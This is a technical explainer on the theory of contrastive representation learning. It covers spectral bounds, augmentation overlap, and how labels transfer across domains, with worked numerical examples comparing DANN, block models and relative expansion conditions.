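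The requirement k > 2m comes from the inequality, not the features. In the four-breed graph, k = m is enough. In an appendix, HaoChen and colleagues let k exceed m by any fixed proportion, with a constant that grows as the proportion shrinks. *A sharp higher-order Cheeger inequality* (Li, 2026) removes the margin altogether for disjoint sets. It proves that some i disjoint sets all have conductance of at most a constant times √(λ_i · log(i+1)), where i is both the number of sets and the index of the eigenvalue, and that the power of the logarithm can't be improved. These sets don't have to cover the graph, so the result doesn't bound ρ_i directly. However, *Approximate Spectral Clustering* (2015) cites a theorem of Oveis Gharan and Trevisan showing that requiring the sets to cover the graph raises the best conductance by at most a factor of i. Combining the two results gives a guarantee with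 only m features, but the error bound grows by a factor of about m².

### Forgetting the start before leaving the class

Up to constants, ε/ρ² is also the chance that the random walk leaves its class before the influence of its starting view fades within the cluster. Each step draws a positive pair, so it changes class with probability at most 2ε. The starting view's influence fades over roughly 1/λ_{m+1} steps, which is about 1/ρ² in the worst case. With ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.1, this takes about 100 steps, during which the walk has at most a 2% chance of changing class.

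In the four-view graph, the walk changes class on 1% of steps. The effect of starting at view 1 rather than view 2 shrinks to about 0.6 of its size with each step, so less than 1% of it is left after ten steps.

An older assumption is that the two views in a positive pair are independent given the class. For a random walk on the augmentation graph, this requires that the position after one step depend on the starting point only through its class.

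### A mixture of Gaussians

Nobody can calculate ε or ρ for real photographs, so HaoChen and colleagues analyse an artificial population for which they can bound both. Each original starts as a point with d′ hidden coordinates, drawn from one of r Gaussian distributions. The Gaussians have different centres, and each has a standard deviation of 1/√d′ in every direction. A fixed function then turns the hidden coordinates into d pixel values, stretching or shrinking distances by a factor of at most s. Augmentation adds random noise to the pixels, with a typical total length τ of at most about 1/√d. The Gaussians' centres must be at least a constant times s·√(log d / d′) apart.

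Suppose there are 10,000 hidden coordinates and 10,000 pixels, and the function leaves distances unchanged, so s = 1. Let the constant in the separation be 6 and let τ be 0.01. Two points from the same Gaussian are typically about 1.4 apart, while two centres can be as little as 0.18 apart, so an algorithm that groups points by distance would have little information for telling the Gaussians apart. But the standard deviation along the line joining the two centres is only 0.01, so even centres this close are 18 standard deviations apart. A boundary halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one point in 10¹⁸, and the noise is too small to change that rate much.

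To bound ρ, HaoChen and colleagues use the Cheeger constant of a distribution, the continuous counterpart of conductance. It is the lowest ratio, over all dividing surfaces, of the probability density along the surface to the probability on the smaller side. A distribution shaped like a dumbbell has a low Cheeger constant because a surface through its neck crosses very little density, whereas a Gaussian has no neck. For small noise, the conductance inside each cluster is at least proportional to the noise multiplied by the Cheeger constant. When k is at least 2r + 2, this makes ρ at least a constant times τ/(s√d).

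With the numbers above, the guaranteed ρ is about 0.0001, so ρ² is about 10⁻⁸. The clusters may be very weakly connected, but ε is below 10⁻¹⁸, so the ratio ε/ρ² is still below about 10⁻¹⁰. Very slight augmentation can therefore be enough if the classes are cleanly separated. The guarantee also holds if several Gaussians share a label.

The calculation assumes an ideal network trained on the whole population.

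### How many images, and how many labels

With finite data, the network minimises the loss on a sample of unlabelled images, and the probe fits a sample of labelled ones. HaoChen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is at most the sum of three parts. In the table, R is again the network's capacity, n_u and n_l are the numbers of unlabelled and labelled images, and W is the limit on the size of the probe's weights.

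| Cause of error | Main term, up to constants | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Links between classes in the population | log k · ε/ρ² | Better augmentations or more features |
| Limited pretraining data | (a power of k) · √(R/n_u) / gap² | More unlabelled images |
| Limited labels | r · W · √(k/n_l) | More labelled images |

The gap in the table is the difference between the (3k/4)-th and k-th largest eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix. A small gap makes it hard to tell from a sample which eigenvectors belong among the first k. The two assumptions about the graph don't guarantee a large gap, because both eigenvalues can come well after the m-th, where m is the number of clusters. A more general theorem in the appendix avoids this problem by allowing the gap to be measured from any earlier eigenvalue, such as the m-th, after which the eigenvalues of a well-clustered graph drop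 clearly.

A network with more capacity may need more unlabelled images for pretraining, but it doesn't need more labels if k stays the same. The network is frozen before any labels are used, so the labels have to determine only the k × r weights of the probe. If the whole network were trained on labels, the number of labels needed would also depend on its capacity.

Increasing k adds features, which raises ρ and reduces the error that comes from the population, but it also gives the probe more weights to learn. In the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues, the number of labels required grows roughly as k³, because W must be at least 2(k + 1) divided by the k-th eigenvalue. They describe the number as linear in k, which is true for a fixed W.

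The theorem's label counts are far too high to guide practice. With 10 classes, 100 features and a k-th eigenvalue near 1, the part of the error due to limited labels falls below 0.1 only after about 40 billion labels, even ignoring constants. The theorem shows what the number of labels needed depends on, but it doesn't explain why a few hundred are often enough.

### Augmentation overlap theory

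Zhang, Wang and Wang reach a similar conclusion for InfoNCE with a different argument in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*. They start with an example in which a low loss doesn't lead to accurate classification. Suppose augmentation is so weak that no two images share a view. A sufficiently flexible network can then assign each image its own random point on a sphere and map all of that image's views to it. Positive pairs match perfectly and the points spread out evenly, so the loss is as low as it can be. But the classes are mixed at random, so with r classes the accuracy is barely better than 1/r. The loss alone can't rule this out, so any guarantee of accuracy needs an assumption about overlap between the views of different images.

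The nodes of their graph are original images instead of views, and two images are linked if some augmentation of one is identical to some augmentation of the other. In the version of November 2025, the theory makes three assumptions:

- The two views in a positive pair belong to different classes with probability q at most.
- Within each class, a path of links connects every pair of images.
- Training brings the features of every positive pair within a distance t of each other.

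If no path within a class needs more than D links, the features of any two images in the class differ by D × t at most. This controls how widely a class can spread. For a classifier that compares a view's features with the average features of each class, the result is

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss + 2Dt + 4√q + e/√n,

where n is the number of negative examples and e is about 2.718. Both losses use averages over the examples or classes they compare, so that their scales match. The lower bound subtracts the same terms and a further D²t²/2. If positive pairs match perfectly, never cross classes and come with unlimited negatives, the two losses are equal.

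The two theories measure connectivity differently. D counts the links on a path and ignores their weight, so a single rare view is enough to connect two halves of a class, even though the class would be almost two clusters by conductance. However, the distance bound t must hold for every positive pair, while the spectral theorem needs only averages. Long paths are a problem for both. All features here have length 1, so they can be at most 2 apart. With t = 0.1 and D = 20, a path can already span that distance, so the assumptions no longer restrict the class's spread.

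Zhang, Wang and Wang argue that their bound covers cases where the spectral one fails. If the classes are completely separate and k is too small, both ε and ρ are 0, and ε/ρ² is undefined. The objection to the published theorem is fair, but it mostly concerns the Cheeger step. If each class is a single connected cluster, λ_{r+1} is above 0, and the eigenvalue version guarantees perfect accuracy with only r features. In their other case, a graph with no overlap between images, the bound with D doesn't apply either, because it assumes that each class is connected. Their theory also has no counterpart to the four-breed graph, in which unconnected breeds share a class.

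#### Stronger augmentation first connects classes, then merges them

In both theories, augmentation has to be strong enough to link images within a class without linking different classes. Stronger augmentation tends to raise ρ, which improves the spectral bound, but eventually it also raises ε, which worsens the bound. In the Gaussian example, ρ grows in proportion to the noise, while ε stays negligible until the noise is large enough to bridge the gap between classes.

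Zhang, Wang and Wang describe the same progression for points scattered around class centres on a sphere. With weak noise, every point is isolated. As the noise increases, some points link up, then each class becomes connected, and then every pair of points in a class is directly linked. With still more noise, the classes begin to overlap. One of their theorems states that each class is connected as soon as any two of its points are linked, but this can't be right for a class with more than two points. Their next theorem gives a higher threshold for connecting the whole class. In high dimensions, collecting more points barely lowers this threshold. This is a reason to prefer crops and colour changes to plain noise, because they can alter an image greatly without changing what it shows.

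They also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes of equal size, and varied how much of each photo the crops kept.

| Share of the picture kept | Probe accuracy | Links between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Most images isolated |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

Accuracy rises and then falls, as the theory predicts. With the smallest crops, the links are almost random, since 90% of randomly chosen pairs would come from different classes. Zhang, Wang and Wang drew 20 views of each image and linked two images if a pretrained network gave some of their views similar features, rather than requiring the images to share a view. The measurement therefore reflects the network as well as the augmentations, which matters because real photographs may hardly ever share a view.

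#### Measuring overlap without labels

The same difficulty affects their measure of overlap. For each view, they compare its feature distance to the farthest view of the same image with its distance to the nearest view of any other image. If the other image's view is closer, they count the view as confused. The share of confused views keeps rising with stronger augmentation, even after accuracy has started to fall, so it can't be used to tell when classes have merged.

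A better indicator is the share of unconfused views at the end of training divided by the share near the start. Under weak augmentation, few views are confused at the start, so the ratio stays near 1. Under suitable augmentation, many views start out confused and training separates many of them, so the ratio is high. If augmentation is too strong, training can't separate them and the ratio falls again. A version that replaces the farthest and nearest views with typical ones is less sensitive to odd crops.

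Across 33 augmentation settings on CIFAR-10, this last version had a correlation of 0.954 with probe accuracy. An earlier label-free measure, which tests how well the features predict an image's rotation, had a correlation of 0.905. The InfoNCE loss was a poor guide to accuracy, staying between 4.8 and 5.0 in most settings while accuracy ranged from about 40% to 80%. This supports the claim that a low loss isn't enough for high accuracy, and that what the features are useful for depends heavily on the choice of augmentation.

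### Labels from the whole population

Both theories bound the average error over the whole population. In the spectral theorem for finite data, the labelled images are a random sample of that population, so a cluster with 1% of the images gets about 1% of the labels. If it gets none, mistakes there add at most one percentage point to the total error.

A few labels may not be enough if they all come from one part of the population. In the four-breed graph with k = 4, labels for Brittanys and Persians determine the probe's scores for those two breeds but not for Bulldogs and Tabbies. The theorem still guarantees that some probe classifies all four breeds correctly, but that probe can't be identified from these labels.

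## How can labels from one domain reach another domain that has none?

In the clock and butterfly example, sketches and photographs are two domains, meaning groups of inputs that show the same classes in different ways. Only the sketches have labels. No links joined the four breeds, but augmentation weakly joins the sketches to the photographs. It also joins the classes, because a tight crop can make a clock hard to tell from a butterfly. If a network is pretrained on all the pictures and a probe is then trained on the sketches, whether the probe classifies the photographs correctly depends on whether the links between domains or the links between classes are stronger.

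### The older approach: make the domains indistinguishable

For years, most methods for this problem were designed to remove the difference between the domains. The reasoning was that if photographs and sketches have the same distribution of features, a classifier that is accurate on one should be accurate on the other. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) turned this idea into a widely used training method, usually called DANN. Two classifiers use features from the same network. The label predictor learns the classes from labelled source inputs, while the domain classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs. Training adjusts the shared network to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier, so the features gradually lose information about the domain.

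The method rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Leaving out terms for the limited size of the sample, it is

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + lowest joint error.

The divergence measures how well a classifier of the chosen type can tell the domains apart. A classifier's joint error is its error on the source plus its error on the target. DANN reduces the source error and the divergence, but it can't measure the joint error because that would require target labels.

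Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example of how much damage the third term can do. Each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −1/2 belong to class 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 belong to class 1. A single rule, "class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2", classifies every input in both domains correctly. If the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart. But class 1 is now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier's source error and target error now add up to 1, so a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target input wrong.

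Reflecting the target inputs instead of shifting them would have matched the domains just as well and put the classes in the right places, but DANN's training objective does not favor the reflection over the shift. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) had already pointed out that a flexible enough network can match two non-overlapping domains through arbitrary transformations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that removing domain information can introduce an unobservable error.

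### Four pictures, four link strengths

Shen and colleagues gave a different account of how labels can transfer, in which the features keep the domains apart. Their smallest example has one node for each combination of class and domain: clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo and butterfly photo. The edge weights take only four values:

- p_0 joins a node to itself
- p_D joins nodes that differ only in domain, such as a clock sketch and a clock photo
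- p_C joins nodes that differ only in class, such as a clock sketch and a butterfly sketch
- p_DC joins nodes that differ in both, such as a clock sketch and a butterfly photo

For example, the weights could be p_0 = 0.15, p_D = 0.04, p_C = 0.05 and p_DC = 0.01. These arise if augmentation leaves a picture at its own node about 76% of the time, changes only its class 13% of the time, only its domain 10% and both 1%.

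Because the graph is so symmetrical, its eigenvectors are simple patterns of plus and minus signs. The table lists the signs in the order clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photo, butterfly photo. The last column gives the eigenvalues after swapping the values of p_D and p_DC.

| Eigenvector | Signs | Eigenvalue | Original weights | p_D and p_DC swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + + + + | p_0 + p_C + p_D + p_DC | 0.25 | 0.25 |
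| Domain | + + − − | p_0 + p_C − p_D − p_DC | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Class | + − + − | p_0 + p_D − p_C − p_DC | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Mixed | + − − + | p_0 + p_DC − p_C − p_D | 0.07 | 0.13 |

These are the eigenvalues of the unnormalised edge-weight matrix. Every node has degree 0.25, so normalising multiplies them all by 4 and leaves their order unchanged.

With k = 3, spectral contrastive training keeps the constant, domain and class eigenvectors and drops the mixed one. The resulting features are (1, 0.77, 0.72) for the clock sketch, (1, 0.77, −0.72) for the butterfly sketch, (1, −0.77, 0.72) for the clock photo and (1, −0.77, −0.72) for the butterfly photo. The second feature gives the domain and the third gives the class. The two labelled sketches differ only in the third feature, so a probe trained on them with a small penalty on large weights uses only that feature. It then classifies both photos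 correctly, even though neither was labelled.

The domains remain easy to tell apart. The domain eigenvalue is larger than the class eigenvalue, so the main division in this graph is between sketches and photos. With k = 2 the network would learn only that division, so the probe couldn't separate the two sketches.

#### The same probe with every photo wrong

If we swap p_D and p_DC, a clock sketch has a stronger link to a butterfly photo (0.04) than to a clock photo (0.01). The class eigenvalue falls to 0.07 and the mixed eigenvalue rises to 0.13, so training with k = 3 keeps the mixed eigenvector and drops the class one. The third feature becomes 0.72 for the clock sketch and the butterfly photo, and −0.72 for the butterfly sketch and the clock photo.

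The sketch features and the probe are the same as before. The probe classifies every sketch correctly and every photo incorrectly, with the same confidence as before. If the target scores are +1 for clocks and −1 for butterflies and the penalty has strength 0.05, the probe gives the clock photo a score of 0.91 with the original weights and −0.91 after the swap, while the clock sketch scores 0.91 in both cases. Testing on held-out sketches or checking for low-confidence predictions would therefore miss the problem, but testing on a single labelled photo would reveal it.

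Unlabelled photos alone aren't enough to check the assumption that p_D exceeds p_DC, however many there are. Swapping p_D and p_DC produces the same graph as exchanging the names "clock photo" and "butterfly photo". The graph and the sketch labels therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and no method that uses only this information can succeed in both. The assumption concerns how the true classes line up with the augmentations, so checking it requires some labels from the target domain or outside knowledge of the domains.

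The reversal also happens with k = 4, when the features include both the class and mixed eigenvectors. These have the same signs on the sketches and opposite signs on the photos. The probe uses both, and the one with the larger eigenvalue outweighs the other. The clock photo's score is 0.28 with the original weights and −0.28 after the swap, so adding the fourth feature brings the probe's scores closer to zero but doesn't change its predictions.

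The difference between the class and mixed eigenvalues is 2(p_D − p_DC), so in principle the probe can work even when the links between domains are very weak. If p_D is 0.0004, p_DC is 0.0001 and p_0 is raised to keep the total the same, training with k = 3 still keeps the class eigenvector and the probe still classifies both photos correctly. But the two eigenvalues are then only 0.0006 apart, down from 0.06. A network that slightly misses the minimum of the loss, or that trains on a limited sample, could easily learn a mixture of the two eigenvectors.

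### Many classes and random links

To see how much data such gaps require, Shen and colleagues used a stochastic block model, a standard type of random graph. It has r classes and two domains, with n inputs per class in each domain. Each pair of inputs is linked independently with probability p_0, p_D, p_C or p_DC, depending on whether the inputs share a class, a domain, both or neither. A positive pair is a link drawn uniformly at random.

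Let g be the smaller of the gaps p_D − p_DC and p_C − p_DC, and let μ be the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights. The theorem assumes that:

- p_0 is larger than both p_D and p_C
- p_D and p_C are both larger than p_DC
- the network has k = r + 1 features
- n is at least a constant times r/g²
- μ is above 0 and at most (p_D − p_DC)/(8·r·p_0)

Then, with probability at least 99.9%, a probe trained on the source satisfies

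target error ≤ (a polynomial in r) / (μ⁴ · g² · n).

The proof starts from the average graph, which replaces every link with its probability. Apart from eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0, this graph has one constant eigenvector, one domain eigenvector, r − 1 class eigenvectors and r − 1 mixed ones. Keeping r + 1 features retains all of these except the mixed eigenvectors, and a probe trained on one domain then makes no errors on the other. A random graph deviates from the average graph by an amount that grows only as √n, while the gaps between the mixed eigenvalues and the others grow in proportion to n. With enough inputs, the leading eigenvectors of the random graph are therefore close to those of the average graph.

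The bound falls in proportion to 1/n, but it is very sensitive to the gaps. If p_D − p_DC is the smaller gap, halving it makes the best available bound 64 times as large, partly because μ must also be smaller. Compensating for this would take an n 64 times as large. If p_C − p_DC is the smaller gap, halving it multiplies the bound by only 4. These figures describe the proof's guarantee, which is extremely loose. If the link probabilities are the four values from the clock and butterfly example, the bound stays above 1 until each group has about 45 billion inputs, ignoring constants and the polynomial in r.

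Guarantees for arbitrary labels need roughly one feature per cluster. Here, r classes in two domains form 2r groups, but there are only r + 1 features. With 40 classes, there are 80 groups and 41 features. The probe therefore can't give every group an arbitrary label, and the missing features are the ones that would let it treat a class differently in the two domains.

Shen and colleagues also prove a version for more domains, where k, the number of features, is the number of domains plus r − 1. With four domains and 40 classes, 43 features are enough for labels from one domain to carry over to the other three. One pretrained network could therefore serve many pairs of domains.

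### Transfer without matching the domains

In a companion result, a linear classifier can also predict the domain from these features, with an error of at most a polynomial in r divided by g⁶n. The proof is almost the same as the one for classes because classes and domains play the same role in the model. A domain classifier trained on one class also works on the others, just as a class probe trained on one domain works on the other.

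The Ben-David bound therefore can't explain the transfer. In the four-node example, a linear classifier separates sketches from photos perfectly, so the divergence is at its maximum and the bound allows any target error, yet the actual error is zero. So transfer doesn't require low divergence, and Zhao and colleagues' example shows that low divergence doesn't guarantee transfer either. In experiments on real pictures, Shen and colleagues found that contrastive features separated domains more clearly than DANN's did.

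Transfer depends on class and domain varying along different directions. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derived the same geometry from a different starting point. They asked what features must look like for probes trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all combinations, and to make the same predictions whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For concepts with two values each, they proved that an input's features must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changes in different concepts must point in perpendicular directions. These conditions are also sufficient. The features in the four-node example satisfy them exactly, with one part for the domain and one for the class.

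However, with two concepts, their theorem requires labels for three of the four combinations, including at least one photo, whereas the probe here is trained on only the two sketch combinations. Existing networks also only partly have this structure. In the image encoders CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, a sum of separate parts accounted for roughly 40–60% of the relevant variation in the features. Encoders with a higher share tended to do better on unseen combinations.

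### An example in which supervised training and DANN can fail

The four-node graph doesn't show that contrastive pretraining has any advantage. Ordinary supervised training on augmented sketches would also classify the photos correctly, because augmentation turns a clock sketch into a clock photo about 10% of the time and into a butterfly photo only 1% of the time. Shen and colleagues therefore constructed a graph in which augmentation can't turn source examples directly into some of the target examples.

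The example has eight inputs, arranged in four pairs around a ring, with one input from each of the two classes in every pair. One pair is the labelled source, and the other three are the unlabelled target. Augmentation can turn an input into its partner or into either member of a neighbouring pair, but never into a member of the opposite pair. An input's link to a neighbour of its own class is stronger than its links to its partner and to a neighbour of the other class combined.

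Supervised training on augmented source inputs determines the predictions for the source and its two neighbouring pairs. Augmenting a source input never produces an input from the opposite pair, so predictions on that pair don't affect the training loss. One of the classifiers that minimise the loss gets both inputs in that pair wrong, an error of 1/3 on the six target inputs.

DANN does use the opposite pair, but only to match the domains. Its network can map all inputs to two points in feature space, with one source input and three target inputs at each. The features then don't distinguish the domains, so the domain classifier can only predict that any input is three times as likely to come from the target. This holds whether the two inputs in the opposite pair are mapped to the correct points or swapped. DANN's objective therefore also has a minimiser with an error of 1/3.

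Contrastive pretraining with k = 3 always gives zero error. The three leading eigenvectors are a constant, one that separates the classes, and one that depends only on position around the ring. The two labelled inputs share a position, so the penalty on the probe's weights makes it use only the class feature. The links between target inputs extend the classes to the opposite pair, two steps from any label. DANN does not use these links because it uses the unlabelled inputs only through their overall distribution.

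The result concerns only which solutions each objective rules out. DANN's objective also has minimisers that classify everything correctly, and training may well find one, since real networks tend to give similar inputs similar features. On one benchmark in the same paper, DANN did about as well as contrastive pretraining when given the same augmentations. More recent evidence suggests that matching domains can do harm when the features are already good. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) found that DANN lowered the score of a frozen language model specialised in finance from 0.90 to 0.80. However, DANN helped two general-purpose models, and the test had only 93 examples.

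#### When the links mislead

Contrastive pretraining can also do worse than the 1/3 in this example. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) swaps the strong and weak links between the source pair and its neighbours and leaves the links within the target unchanged. The probe then gets all six target inputs wrong because the target's structure, though still sound, now connects each of them to the wrong label.

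Their remedy changes the labelled examples and leaves the pretrained features as they are. Someone who knows how the domains differ designs an augmentation that makes source inputs resemble target inputs of the same class. For example, Qu and Xie pasted animals from wildlife camera pictures onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. In the ring, a suitable augmentation brings the error back to zero. The method works by adding information about the correct match between domains, which the unlabelled graph doesn't contain.

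The wildlife pictures also violate the theorem's conditions, according to Qu and Xie's estimates. They trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of groups and used the error rates to measure link strength. This method requires labels from both domains. They obtained 0.116 for p_D, 0.071 for p_C and 0.076 for p_DC. Contrastive pretraining raised the score on unseen cameras only from 30.4 to 31.2. On tumour images from unseen hospitals, where the estimates satisfied the conditions, it raised accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%.

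This contrast fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. The condition p_C > p_DC is violated by only 0.005, and the reversal in the four-node graph comes from a different violation, p_D < p_DC. The tumour network was also pretrained on unlabelled images from the tumour dataset, while the wildlife network was pretrained on ImageNet and so may have had little opportunity to link the cameras.

### How far the block model is from real pictures

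Shen and colleagues describe their set-up as "highly stylized". All inputs are equally common, all groups are the same size, and the same four probabilities apply throughout, so a clock is linked to a butterfly as strongly as to a watch. The model therefore cannot represent a case where one class is mismatched across domains while every other class lines up correctly. In a real collection, for example, sketched clocks might resemble photographed watches more than photographed clocks.

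Assuming that links are independent is a larger departure from real augmentation graphs, where all the views of one original are linked to one another and links therefore come in tight bundles. Independent links spread evenly across each group, so a random walk can reach any part of the group in a few steps. This rules out the long, thin clusters in which labels spread slowly. The model is also very dense, because it links each input to a fixed share of all the others, while two real photographs almost never share a view.

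The theorem also assumes that every source input is labelled and that the network minimises the loss exactly. Some of the other conditions are stricter than necessary. HaoChen and colleagues later used a more general graph and needed no counterpart to p_C > p_DC, requiring only that links between domains be stronger within a class than across classes.

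## How strong must the links between domains be in a general graph?

In the four-node graph, every eigenvector is a simple pattern of plus and minus signs. General graphs rarely have such patterns, so HaoChen and colleagues (2022) analyzed random walks instead of calculating eigenvectors. They proved that the links between domains can be very weak, as long as they lead to the right class much more often than to a wrong one.

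The graph has m clusters. The source contains one cluster for each of the r classes, and the target contains another for each. Any other clusters hold the rest of the pretraining data. The network trains on all the clusters, but only the source has labels. In the breed example, the source consists of Brittanys and Persians and the target of Bulldogs and Tabbies, but this time weak links join the breeds.

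### Three kinds of link

Suppose the edge weight of every Bulldog view divides as follows:

- 99.74% stays inside the Bulldog cluster
- 0.1% goes to Brittanys, which belong to the same class in the other domain
- 0.01% goes to Persians, which belong to the other class in the other domain

The remaining 0.15% goes to Tabbies, which are in the same domain as Bulldogs but a different class. The four clusters are equally large, and the same percentages apply to each.

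Without links between breeds, the four leading eigenvalues would all be 1. With these links, they are 1, 0.9978, 0.9968 and 0.995, a change that makes almost no difference to a probe with labels for all four breeds.

The difference between 0.1% and 0.01% greatly affects the predictions of a probe with labels for only Brittanys and Persians. The class pattern, which separates dogs from cats, has an eigenvalue of 0.9968. The mixed pattern, which groups Brittanys with Tabbies and Persians with Bulldogs, has an eigenvalue of 0.995. As in the four-node graph, the pattern with the larger eigenvalue, here the class pattern, decides the predictions for the target. The gap between the eigenvalues is 0.0018, twice the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. Links inside the clusters contribute equally to both eigenvalues, so they don't affect the gap.

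### The relative expansion condition

Let δ be the largest share of any view's edge weight that leaves its cluster. Let η be the smallest share of any target view's edge weight that goes to its own class in the source. HaoChen and colleagues call their condition relative expansion. It requires η to be at least 8 times each of the following:

- δ²
- the largest share of any target view's edge weight that goes to a wrong source class

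The 8 is a convenient constant that makes the proof work. In the breed example, δ is 0.0026 and η is 0.001. The share going to a wrong source class is 0.0001, so η must be at least 0.0008, and it is. The δ² condition only requires η to be at least about 0.00005.

Squaring δ makes the condition much easier to meet. If 1% of each view's weight leaves its cluster, the condition holds when at least 0.08% goes to the right source class and no more than 0.01% goes to any wrong one.

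Links between classes within a domain matter only through their contribution to δ. The block model of Shen and colleagues also required p_C to exceed p_DC, because it had only r + 1 features. Those features had to include the domain pattern and leave out the mixed ones, and the domain eigenvalue exceeds the mixed eigenvalue only if p_C exceeds p_DC. HaoChen and colleagues use at least 2m features, which is enough to include all these patterns.

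The four-node graph of sketches and photos doesn't satisfy relative expansion, although labels transfer correctly in it. Its η is 0.16, only four times the 0.04 that goes to the wrong source class. Its δ is 0.4, so 8δ² is 1.28, but a share can't exceed 1. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

### How label propagation differs

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) had already studied a similar problem in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*. They start with a teacher, a classifier that is informative on the source domain but may be entirely wrong on the target. A second classifier must agree with the teacher as often as possible on the source, and must assign the same label throughout the neighbourhood of nearly every unlabelled input in both domains. A neighbourhood consists of an input's augmentations and anything very close to them. Because overlapping neighbourhoods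 must have the same label, labels spread from source to target.

Two conditions make this work. First, neighbourhoods have to connect the domains within each class. If we take any part of a class's combined source and target clusters that holds at most half of them, adding its neighbours must multiply its size by at least c, where c is greater than 1, or cover both clusters. Second, only a small share v of inputs may have an input of another class in their neighbourhood. The result is

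target error ≤ 8 · max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · (frequency ratio) · v / margin.

The frequency ratio is the largest ratio between a cluster's frequency in the target and its counterpart's frequency in the source. The margin is the teacher's lead for the right class over any other class in each source cluster. With two classes, a teacher that is right 80% of the time has a margin of 0.6. If c is 2, the frequency ratio is 1 and v is 0.001, the target error is at most 4%. The error goes to 0 as v does, even if the teacher keeps making mistakes. Lang and colleagues use related expansion conditions for weak supervisors.

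According to HaoChen and colleagues, this theory requires links between domains within a class to be stronger than links between classes within a domain. Cai and colleagues don't state their assumption as a comparison of links, but the breed example shows the difficulty. Bulldogs have stronger links to Tabbies (0.15%) than to Brittanys (0.1%), so a neighbourhood wide enough to connect the two breeds of dog is likely to connect dogs to cats too. Relative expansion holds in this example because it doesn't depend on how these two links compare.

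The difference matters in an example from HaoChen and colleagues with four clusters: photos of dogs, photos of cats, sketches of dogs and sketches of cats. One task is to learn to tell dogs from cats using labelled photos, then classify the sketches. Another is to learn to tell photos from sketches using labelled pictures of dogs, then classify the pictures of cats. Photo and sketch are the domains in the first task and the classes in the second. Shen and colleagues found in experiments that labels can transfer in both tasks.

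A theory that requires stronger links between domains than between classes can explain only one of the two results. The first task would require photos of dogs to have stronger links to sketches of dogs than to photos of cats, and the second would require the opposite. Relative expansion can hold for both tasks at once because it compares each of these links with the link between photos of dogs and sketches of cats, which differ in both class and domain.

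### Preconditioned feature averaging

The theorems of HaoChen and colleagues don't cover a linear probe trained in the usual way. They apply to a linear classifier whose weights come from a direct calculation, called preconditioned feature averaging:

1. Average the k × k matrix f(x)f(x)ᵀ over all views, labelled or not. This gives the covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each class i, average the features over the labelled source, counting views of other classes as zero. Call the result b_i. If the classes are equally common, it is the class mean multiplied by the same constant for every class.
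3. Multiply each b_i by Σ^(t−1), where t is a whole number chosen in advance.
4. Assign a view x to the class with the highest score f(x)·Σ^(t−1)b_i.

With t = 1, the third step changes nothing and the class averages serve as the weights. A larger t gives more influence to directions in which the features vary more. For features that minimise the spectral contrastive loss, these are the directions with larger eigenvalues in the graph. Computing the covariance requires no labels, so it can be done with target data as well as source data.

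#### Proof for exact features

Suppose first that the network has enough features to reproduce the graph exactly, so that f(x)·f(x′) equals w(x,x′)/(w(x)w(x′)). Write S for the source, S_i for its views of class i, w(S) for the total degree of the source and w(x,S_i) for the total edge weight between x and S_i. The average b_i counts each view x′ in S_i with weight w(x′)/w(S). Therefore

f(x)·b_i = the sum over x′ in S_i of [w(x′)/w(S)] · [w(x,x′)/(w(x)w(x′))] = [w(x,S_i)/w(x)] / w(S).

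The ratio w(x,S_i)/w(x) is the chance that one step of the random walk from x ends in S_i. Since w(S) is the same for every class, the classifier chooses the source class that the walk is most likely to reach. Relative expansion ensures that this is the right class for every target view.

Each extra factor of Σ adds one step to the walk, because Σ averages over every view that the walk could visit on the way. For any t,

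f(x)·Σ^(t−1)b_i = (the chance that a t-step walk from x ends in S_i) / w(S).

On the four-node graph, a walk from the clock photo reaches the two labelled sketches with the following chances.

| Steps t | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.112 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 0.2488 | 0.2481 | 0.0007 |

The difference is half of 0.52ᵗ − 0.28ᵗ, where 0.52 and 0.28 are the normalised eigenvalues of the class and mixed patterns. It shrinks because the links between nodes are so strong that the walk soon becomes almost equally likely to be at any node.

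The clock sketch's lead for the right class shrinks even faster, so the photo's lead rises from 30% of the sketch's at t = 1 to 55% at t = 2 and more than 99% at t = 10. Each extra step reduces the mixed pattern more than the class pattern, so the classifier's scores come to depend almost entirely on class.

### Why a longer walk can help

A real network has far fewer features than the graph has views, so it keeps only the k largest eigenvalues of the normalised adjacency matrix. The largest eigenvalue it loses is 1 − λ_{k+1}, where λ_i is the i-th smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. If λ_{k+1} is 1/3, the missing part can be as large as 2/3. In the breed example, the walk's lead for the right class after one step is only 0.0009, so the missing part could easily outweigh it.

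With t steps, the missing part falls to (2/3)ᵗ, which is about 0.0007 at t = 18. The four eigenvalues that describe the breeds are close to 1 and change little. The lead grows to about 0.015, because the walk has more steps in which to cross to the right source class. Raising the covariance to a power therefore removes much of the error from having few features.

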